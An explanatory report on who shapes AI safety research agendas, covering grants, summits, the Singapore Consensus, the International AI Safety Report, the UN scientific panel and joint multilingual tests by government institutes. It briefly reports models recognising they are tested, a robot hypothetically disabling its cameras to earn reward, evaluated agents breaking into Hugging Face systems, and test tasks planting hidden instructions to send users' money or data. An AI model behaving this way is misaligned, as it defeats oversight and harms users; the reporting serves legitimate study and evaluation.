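# Who sets research priorities on AI safety and AI's effects on work outside the United States

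## What is a research agenda, and how can anyone set one for AI?

A research agenda is a set of questions that an institution says researchers should study first, whether or not it funds the work. Governments, international organisations, companies, universities and charitable foundations all publish agendas for artificial intelligence (AI). Their questions include whether a system will do what its developers intended, whether it could help someone build a weapon, and how it will affect wages. The choice of questions matters because evidence exists only on those that someone has studied. A government that wants to regulate hiring software, or to judge whether a new model can break into computer networks, has to rely on the studies that exist.

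An agenda differs from an evidence synthesis, which sums up what research has already found. The best-known synthesis in this field is the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and 29 national governments back. Its companion agenda is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues.

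No single body sets the research agenda for AI. Many groups publish lists of priorities, and they borrow from one another. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on earlier lists from the British government's AI institute, the companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the US standards agency NIST and several groups of academics. The British institute published its own list of questions on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* also referred applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, for further ideas. None of these bodies can give the others orders, but each can make some research easier to do and some harder, in five main ways.

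### Five ways of steering research

The easiest way to set an agenda is to publish a list of priorities. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) was drafted with input from people at a 2015 conference and became the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Nobody has to follow such a list, but it influences research by showing newcomers which problems their colleagues will take seriously. It works best when the problems are small enough to start on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offers five, suggests experiments for each, and explains them using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two of the problems are how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase because that route is faster, and how to stop it from switching off its own cameras so that it sees no mess and earns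 its reward.

Grants are more forceful because they pay people to follow the list. The Alignment Project, which the British institute leads, gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page. Researchers first send in a short outline. If the institute shortlists it, a staff member called a research sponsor works with them on the full proposal. A separate panel then judges the result on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity, and a proposal must pass on all five, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The sponsor does not sit on the panel, but the funder has already influenced the research before awarding any money, by choosing the outline and helping to develop it into a full proposal.

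A third method is to write an institute's mandate, the statement of what it exists to do. The British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and a minister can assign them new questions without running a competition for funds. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, did so. He renamed the institute, created a team to work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse of AI, and ruled out some topics. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

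Whoever controls a model or a dataset can also steer research by granting or refusing access. Many safety questions can only be studied with access to the model itself, sometimes before its public release, and the company that built it decides who may test it and how deeply. The British institute advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff. Summarising a comparison of such institutes by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, Iyer (2024) writes in *From Safety to Innovation* that they have very little regulatory authority and need good relations with the companies to get access to the models, which raises the fear that they will go easy on the firms they examine. Their government status gives them some leverage, usually more than a university researcher has. A tax office has the same power over research when it decides which economists may read its payroll files.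 This steering is hard to see from outside because a study that never gets its data is never published.

The last way to set an agenda is to host the meeting where people draw it up. A host can choose the guests, the theme and the boundaries of the discussion. Singapore hosted the May 2026 meeting that produced the latest Consensus, which covers technical safety research but not research on AI policy. Governments have done something similar on a much larger scale with the AI summits.

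### Safety, security and responsible AI

Three labels cover most of this work. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. One example is a study of whether a model hides its abilities from its testers. AI security is the part of AI safety that deals with national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It includes checking whether a chatbot gives usable instructions for growing a pathogen. Responsible AI is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and rights in how people build and use AI, such as checking whether recruitment software marks down women.

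Officials redraw these borders in practice, and the label they choose ends up in the rules on who may apply for funding. Britain is the clearest case because its institute changed its label while it was giving out grants.

In 2024 the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as aiming to protect society from "present and future harms" (*Systemic AI safety fast grants*). It used the grants to widen the AI Safety Institute's remit from the models to their effects on society, Computer Weekly reported from the Seoul summit that May. The guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), used AI-generated misinformation to illustrate which projects were eligible. Retraining a model to make fewer false statements was out of scope, but helping people trust genuine digital content when surrounded by unreliable AI output was in scope. The suggested topics included schools,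 courts, water supply, democracy and the labour market, so sociologists and labour economists had reason to apply. The institute chose 20 projects.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee explaining the institute's new name, Kyle (2025) said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, while other programmes in the department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. The next grant scheme followed within weeks. In a March press release, the UK government (2025) said the money would go to researchers with "clear, tangible security solutions". The scheme's rules, on the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, call for research that "aligns with AISI's remit" and list cyberattacks and misuse as typical fields. Later that year, the Alignment Project applied a similar test, telling applicants that work on data privacy qualified only if it had a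 link to "AI safety and security risks".

People disagree about how much the change mattered. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Meyer (2025), reporting on the announcement for *Fortune*, wrote that the old institute had also focused partly on misinformation and bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

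The grant documents support the critics on one point, since the 2024 guidance openly invited work on society at large and the 2025 calls offered much less room for it. But they do not show that British priorities narrowed to weapons and hacking alone. The Alignment Project, which came after the renaming, funds research on keeping AI under human control. In his letter, Kyle mentions dangers that might come from the models rather than from the people misusing them. British "security" also covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which most people would call crime. The older word had critics too. In October 2024, months before the change, Iyer noted a concern that the narrow focus on "safety" was already pushing other harms aside.

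### Why research on jobs grew up separately

Most research on AI and jobs sits outside all three labels, though it could have been included. Russell and colleagues put the economy first among their short-term priorities, and the first item under that heading was forecasting which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how the wages of less skilled workers would change. They also asked about apprenticeships, tax, basic income and whether gross domestic product would still be a useful measure. Soon afterwards, Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on economics, privacy, fairness and policy, but they left it to others so that they could write about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended.

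Part of the explanation is probably practical. Studying accidents requires a model, some computing power and an experiment, while studying employment requires wage records, surveys of firms and households, and often several years for the effects to appear. Labour economists had already used such material to study earlier waves of automation, and international organisations such as the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, were already comparing labour markets across countries. They therefore had the methods and data to study AI's effects on employment, which computer scientists mostly lacked.

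The British grants of 2024 were a rare attempt to bring the fields together. The guidance included questions about what would encourage firms to use AI alongside their workers instead of replacing them, and whether AI could help with retraining. For background, it referred applicants to a 2011 work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

### The summits, 2023 to 2026

The first AI summit, which the British government called the AI Safety Summit, met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* counts about 28 countries and the European Union as participants. The summit had direct results for research. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* recounts that Britain and the United States announced safety institutes, and a panel of experts began the synthesis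 that became the International AI Safety Report.

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and put innovation and inclusion beside safety in the title of its declaration. The experts' interim report came out as the summit opened. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the United States launched an international network of safety institutes.

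France changed the summit's name and theme. It held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). Much of the summit was about investment, including a French commitment of €109 billion. Sixty-one countries signed a declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and Britain refused to sign. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says they feared slower innovation and felt the text did too little on security. Britain renamed its institute three days after the summit closed.

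The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), a term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. India moved the emphasis to development, under the slogan "People, Planet and Progress". The declaration has seven pillars, including workers' skills, energy efficiency, the use of AI in science and wider access to AI resources (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Bologa notes that it never uses the words "risk" or "safety". About 90 countries and organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Bologa attributes this wide support to how little the declaration requires, because its frameworks and playbooks are voluntary and it sets no firm expectations about testing or disclosure.

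The summits' theme moved from frontier risk to economic development in a little over two years. The research bodies changed more slowly. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists the Bletchley Declaration and a set of company safety commitments among the series' early achievements. The expert report that began at Bletchley still appears. A host can change the subject for a few days and draw attention to neglected questions, but an institute with staff and a budget keeps working after the summit ends, whatever theme the next host chooses.

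Switzerland will host the global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* lists two priorities. The first is prosperity, and the second includes safety, which is back in the summit's wording. The Swiss expect running costs of about 6 million francs and have said that sponsors will not get undue influence over the event. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit in 2028.

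### Why the United States still matters

The United States has hosted none of these summits, but it still matters to research in other countries, mainly because American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, control the leading models. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it.) A safety institute in London, Tokyo or Singapore needs an American firm's cooperation to examine one of those models before its release.

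American money also goes abroad. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are among the backers of the Alignment Project, alongside the British, Canadian and Australian governments. Official American documents serve as templates too. According to Iyer, Japan modelled its AI guidelines on a risk framework from NIST.

People matter as much as money here, because many of the people who write the international documents work in the United States. The steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had fourteen members. Four came from American universities or US-based organisations, including two from the University of California, Berkeley, and five came from Chinese institutions.

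## Who writes the international lists and reports on AI risk?

Scientists from many countries jointly write three documents on AI risk. Two of them are the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The newest is from a United Nations panel of 40 experts, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Safety Report and the UN report synthesize existing evidence, but they also influence research, because their writers decide which risks get a chapter and identify where evidence is lacking. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus.

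### How people get onto the lists

The Consensus has the least formal process for choosing contributors. Most of them attended the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, and commented on a draft. Bengio and colleagues list all the contributors with their employers, say that each took part as an individual, and mention no nominations by governments. Three organisations provided the secretariat: the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singaporean government agency for digital media and telecoms; Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group; and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

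Governments nominate people for the Safety Report only as advisers. More than 30 people wrote the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with two lead writers under Bengio: Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national computing institute. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on their work. Its members are nominated by governments, including those of China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, and by the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

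Thirty nations nominated advisers for the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The second edition names 29, and the United States is not among them. Twenty-nine governments also back the report, so the omission does not look like a mistake. American researchers and companies are still heavily involved. Eleven of the 33 writers under Bengio work at American institutions such as Stanford, Harvard and Princeton, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the text.

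Governments have the most power over who sits on the UN's AI panel. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 with resolution 79/325 and asked it for yearly reports that inform policy without prescribing it. AP (2026) reported that the UN's telecoms agency, its education and science agency UNESCO, and its technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats. The Secretary-General then nominated the members. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN (2026) meeting record.

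The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also complained about how the UN had chosen the members, and said her government would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Ukraine backed the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The panel also has two Chinese experts. Twelve of the 40 members are listed under African, Latin American or Caribbean countries, a much larger share than among the Singapore contributors.

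### Who drafts, and who can object?

The 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates the 2025 original, which Singapore's organisers called a "living document". Its lead writers are Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. The draft combined the 2025 text with research proposals from the Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. It then went to the fourteen-member steering committee and everyone taking part in the conference. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the May meeting, and participants commented there and in writing. The text was then revised several times, with the aim of keeping the points on which researchers broadly agreed, and published in July.

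This procedure probably favours whatever was in the first draft. A topic already in the Safety Report starts with a paragraph and references, while a topic from outside needs someone to raise it and the other participants not to object. The procedure also hides disagreement. Bengio and colleagues describe no vote and give no threshold for broad agreement, so a reader cannot tell whether a missing topic failed to win support or never came up.

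The Safety Report goes through more layers of review. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then goes to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". The nominees give only technical feedback. The writing team has full discretion over the content, with Bengio ultimately responsible, so a government can object to a passage through its nominee but cannot remove it. Britain also has a less visible influence, because staff from its AI Security Institute run the secretariat with staff from Mila, the Montreal AI research institute where Bengio works.

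The UN panel's government-appointed members wrote its preliminary report themselves. They first met in March 2026 and finished the report in about three months, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). They describe the text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. Staff from the United Nations University helped draft it but answered to the panel on content.

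In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden (2026) compared the panel with the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They found it unclear whether states could filter the AI panel's findings in the same way, and whether the panel set its own agenda. The panel has since stated that the UN does not review or approve its findings, in a September press release titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Whether it sets its own agenda is less clear, since it chooses topics for short briefs but has also offered to take on tasks that member states set.

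States cannot edit the panel's findings, but they can still argue about related matters, such as support for the panel. The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for governments that first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and moves to New York in May 2027. In late November 2026, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on supporting the panel and the Dialogue, by 79 votes to 57 with more than 40 abstentions. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

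The stated objections were to the Russian text, so the vote does not necessarily show that support has collapsed since February. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence another UN process on digital policy before talks on it had properly begun. Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Both the EU and Canada had welcomed the panel in February, and Japan, which also voted no, helps to pay for it. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

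### What the Consensus covers

The 2026 Consensus sorts research into four areas. Risk assessment means finding out what harm a system could do and how likely that harm is, for example by testing whether the system can carry out a cyberattack. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and check the result. Control means monitoring a running system and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience deals with failures that the other three don't prevent, and the suggestions for it include patching vulnerable software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing reports of serious incidents.

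In 2025, resilience was a topic within control, one of three areas, as IMDA officials explained in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Bengio and colleagues have since given it its own heading because cases of misuse and malfunction were growing and prevention had not been enough. They also singled out three problems that had become more pressing over the year. One is misuse, particularly cyberattacks and sexual images of real people. Another is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

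The last of the three is that some models can now detect when they are being tested. When Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output said so often that it seemed to be in a test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Bengio and colleagues therefore want tests that are harder for models to recognize. A companion report covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and gives ten principles for managing their risks.

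The agenda excludes research on AI policy and on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It covers how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, for example, but not whether fines would make companies do it. Yet according to its summary, many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. On sexual images of children, the agenda describes the science as fairly mature and the obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards. There are good reasons to exclude policy, since scientists from rival countries can agree on how to test a model more easily than on who should regulate it. But the exclusion leaves out research on how to get companies to use safety methods, which the agenda itself identifies as an obstacle to progress.

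Jobs get less attention. The text under "AI agents in the economy", one of the headings written for policymakers, is about reliability. It says that companies hesitate to use agents they cannot trust, and recommends research on containing agents' mistakes, stopping outsiders from hijacking agents with hidden instructions, and tracing agents' actions. This research would help firms that want to use agents, but it does not cover the people whose work the agents might do.

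Employment does appear in the part on downstream impacts, which covers what happens to society once people use a system. That part lists labour among the subjects for field studies, along with inequality, misinformation, privacy and mental health, and cites research by Anthropic on how AI may be affecting labour markets. Bengio and colleagues call the whole area "greatly under-emphasized" in current research. They do not say which questions about work should come first, what data would answer them or who should collect it, although they give that sort of detail for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

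### What the two syntheses leave to each other

The Safety Report covers jobs more fully, with a section on labour markets, but its scope has narrowed in other ways. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues concentrate on what they call emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped four subjects covered in the 2025 edition: bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. They explain that a narrower report would complement other efforts, of which they name only the UN panel.

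The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a remit wide enough to cover these subjects. Its *Preliminary Report* page lists seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Resolution 79/325 excludes only military AI. The panel reads this as also excluding the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where it relates to military matters.

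Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gives much less attention to the everyday harms of existing systems and the inequalities behind them. That criticism is fairer to some parts of the report than to others. The panel does discuss languages that AI serves badly. It gives the example of Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which translation software has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Its list of gaps also includes the lack of a standard way to measure and report AI's use of energy, water and minerals over its full life cycle.

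That list is the nearest the UN panel comes to an agenda. It has seven entries, which the panel offers as examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether time saved on single tasks adds up to growth in the whole economy;
- what AI is doing to jobs, where research so far allows no clear conclusion;
- how far AI really helps people without state backing to make biological or chemical weapons;
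- what AI costs the environment;
- what the supply chain does to the places it runs through, from mines to discarded hardware;
- whether rules and voluntary codes work, given that more than 40 types exist and few people measure their results;
- how effects on individuals build up into effects on culture and public life.

The Singapore Consensus covers little of the panel's list. The weapons question is central to it, and it mentions jobs and the effects on individuals under downstream impacts. It has no separate headings for economy-wide productivity, the environment or the supply chain. Whether rules work is largely a question for policy research, which the Consensus excludes. Most of the gaps the panel finds are in economics and the other social sciences, while the Consensus mostly sets out work for computer scientists.

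### Counting the Singapore contributors

The 2026 Consensus lists 120 different people, two of them twice. The table below sorts them by employer and the employer's home country, which gives a rough picture of who took part. People with two employers are counted under the one named first. Research institutes such as Mila and the Shanghai AI Lab are counted with the universities, and Google DeepMind is counted as British.

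| Employer's home | Companies | Government | Universities and research institutes | Non-profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 0 | 4 | 19 | 32 |
| Singapore | 4 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| Mainland China | 5 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 22 |
| Britain | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Elsewhere, and international bodies | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| No clear home country | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 35 | 43 | 120 |

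Some of these labels are debatable. Concordia AI is strictly a social enterprise, and a few of the smaller groups listed as non-profits could be classified differently. Up to four of the seven with no clear home country could count as American, which would put the United States ahead of Singapore. None of these changes would alter the broad result that employers in the United States, Singapore and China account for more than 70 per cent of the names.

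Singapore's large share is mostly to be expected, since it was the host, but China's is more striking. The Chinese contributors include professors and staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. They worked on a common list with people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft while the Chinese and American governments were treating AI as a contest. None of the 32 people with American employers works for the government. The US government also nominated no adviser to the Safety Report and voted against the UN panel, so American views reach all three documents through companies, universities and non-profits.

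Of the 120 people on the list, the largest group works for non-profits. The Future of Life Institute alone has seven people on the list, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have six between them. Two people work for Indian employers, and no employer is clearly based in Africa or Latin America, which adds to a wider complaint about whose problems such lists reflect. Nobody on the list works for a trade union, a labour ministry or the International Labour Organization, which may help explain why employment is mentioned only once, as a single word in a list.

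The table counts everyone equally, from lead writers to guests who said little, although their contributions differed. Of the 120 people, 26 served on the steering committee, coordinated the writing or ran the secretariat. Half of these came from the three organisations behind the secretariat: six from IMDA, four from Concordia AI and three from the Future of Life Institute. If influence comes from organising and drafting, it is much more concentrated than the table suggests.

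### Does one small circle define the field?

Besides Bengio, at least ten contributors to the Singapore Consensus worked on the 2026 Safety Report as writers, advisers or staff. They include two of the three lead writers, Casper and Mindermann, and three members of the steering committee: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Because the Consensus takes much of its material from the Safety Report, these people were partly agreeing with their own earlier work.

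Ideas spread by the same route. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in useless measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The Consensus uses the phrase and credits the Safety Report. The phrase also appears in the summary of the UN panel's report. The idea is reasonable, but someone who finds it in all three places could easily mistake it for the finding of three separate groups.

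Tucker and colleagues make a similar point about the UN panel, writing that its emphasis on frontier AI mirrors the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They object that the panel never explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the choices reflect considered judgement or just who was on the panel. They do not doubt those members' integrity. They also want more detail about the panel's funding, because it names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions.

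In July the panel listed some subjects for short briefs, starting with the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. The first brief, published on 21 September, was about loss of control, a subject on which Bengio has warned for years. It examined how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system, outside the laboratory. A critic may say that Bengio's priorities were put first. But the panel had said it would write about pressing issues as they arose, and it would have been strange to ignore agents breaking into another company's computers.

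The overlap arguably keeps the documents consistent. The Consensus uses the Safety Report's definition of general-purpose AI and borrows its layered approach, in which each safeguard is meant to catch what the previous one missed. A government scientist can therefore take a risk from one document and look up the open research questions in the other without checking whether the two mean the same thing. But the overlap also means that the two documents can have the same gaps, and that their agreement should count for less than agreement between independently written documents.

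The other defence is that governments bring in outsiders. Twenty-nine of them nominate advisers to the Safety Report, and the General Assembly appointed the UN panel from a long list of candidates. The nominees have less influence over the Safety Report than readers might expect from their number, because they only comment on the text and the writers decide what it says. Giving the nominees a veto would widen control of the text, but it would also let governments remove findings they disliked, and few readers would trust the report more.

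The charge that a small circle writes these documents fits the Consensus and the Safety Report, which overlap closely in people and text, but it fits the UN panel only in part. Apart from Bengio, only a few of the panel's 40 members had visible roles in the other two documents. Leslie Teo of Singapore contributed to the Consensus, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran helped write the first edition. The panel's report also covers culture, child safety, the environment and human rights, at a time when the Safety Report was dropping some of these topics. Where the charge does fit the panel, it is more because of what the panel chose to put first than because of who belongs to it.

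Openness about how the panel makes its choices would settle more of this than another round of appointments. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it picks its topics, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views, along with declarations of each member's interests. These critics include Virginia Dignum, who served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Britain's delegate made a similar request on the day of the appointments in February. He urged the 40 members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make the rules public.

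## What do government AI safety institutes study, and how do their mandates differ?

Government AI safety institutes mostly study how to test AI models: what to ask a model, how to mark its answers and how far to trust the score. Unlike the scientists who wrote the Singapore Consensus, the institutes employ staff who can run experiments on the questions they choose. Nine countries and the European Union pool some of this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The members' institutes have quite different jobs at home. For example, one enforces a law, and another belongs to an agency that promotes the digital economy.

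### From safety to measurement

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, and these ten were still its only members in July 2026. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement of intent that led to the Network, but they take part only through the EU. China and India are not members.

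Shortly before the Network's launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions, and they thought it was more a gathering than an organisation. They suggested that Chinese researchers or university centres could join as associates or observers, and that members should work on evaluations, shared standards and ways of exchanging information. They added that exchanging information would be hard because a company may be less willing to let one government test its model if nine others will see the results.

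The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with four broad areas of work, set out in its *Mission Statement* (2024): research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Its members' plans included studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, running joint testing exercises, and developing shared ways of interpreting test results. They also promised to share information and tools with countries "at all levels of development".

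They also published a research agenda on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video. They asked researchers to test how well existing methods of labelling this content resist tampering, to look for new methods, and to stop models from producing harmful material such as sexual images of children. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for this work, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024).

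The $11 million total is a poor guide to what researchers received. It includes only one year of South Korea's pledge of $1.8 million a year for four years, and all four years would bring it to almost $17 million. The largest government contribution was $3.8 million from USAID, the American foreign aid agency. That money covered safe and responsible AI in the countries USAID worked with, and synthetic content was only part of this work. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025. The rest of the total came from the Knight Foundation ($3 million), Australia's national science agency (about $1.4 million a year), the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists support ($1 million), and the Omidyar Network ($250,000).

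The name change came out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became the Network's coordinator; the United States had been its first chair. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government press release announcing the changes, uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name. Ministers and officials spoke instead of trust, adoption and rigorous testing.

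Two months later the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Nearly all the points of agreement are about running and reporting tests well. For example, members agreed that evaluators should decide a test's purpose beforehand and describe the test fully enough for others to repeat it. The advice to test models in different languages and cultures keeps part of the earlier commitment to inclusion. The points omit synthetic content, the subject of the Network's only joint research agenda.

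One open question shows how far the focus had moved. In 2024 the members had agreed on six qualities that a good risk assessment should have. In 2026 they left open whether an evaluator needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the system being tested could lead to harm. Some tests don't use one because they only compare how well models perform. But a government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs that theory to make much use of the score.

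### Joint tests across languages

The Network began its joint tests before it was renamed. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its use of several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, and the Network kept returning to that problem in later exercises.

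In February 2025 the members asked whether a model that is safe in English is also safe in other languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe translating about 700 English prompts into nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore's institute tested two models with them, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model marked the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the marks.

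Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though every language was within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The models were most vulnerable to jailbreaks and protected intellectual property well. Human markers noticed that in Malay, Mandarin, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. They also noticed that in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, the models tended to avoid flat refusals, which speakers might find rude. Both habits make refusals harder to count. Vij and colleagues concluded that automatic marking still needed human oversight and that literal translation was not good enough. They ran most of the tests only once, so the ranking of individual languages deserves little weight.

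### Testing agents

The next exercise, also in 2025, was the largest. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each received 156 tasks per language, along with simulated software tools. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third kind was an ordinary request with a hidden risk, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

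The larger model passed about 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent, compared with best scores of about 99 per cent in the earlier test of chat models. These low pass rates overstate how unsafe the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. Because a low pass rate can reflect both dangerous behaviour and poor execution, Seah and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately.

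Two other models also marked the agents' work. Their marks differed from the human markers' on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the language, usually because the models were more lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so cheap automatic marking is probably least reliable in the countries that might gain most from it.

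Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Its institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models on 119 hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. A model allowed to process 5 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, solved hardly any more puzzles than it did with 2.5 million. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made one model perform worse. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but it is listed as Model F in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work.

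### Singapore and South Korea test for leaks

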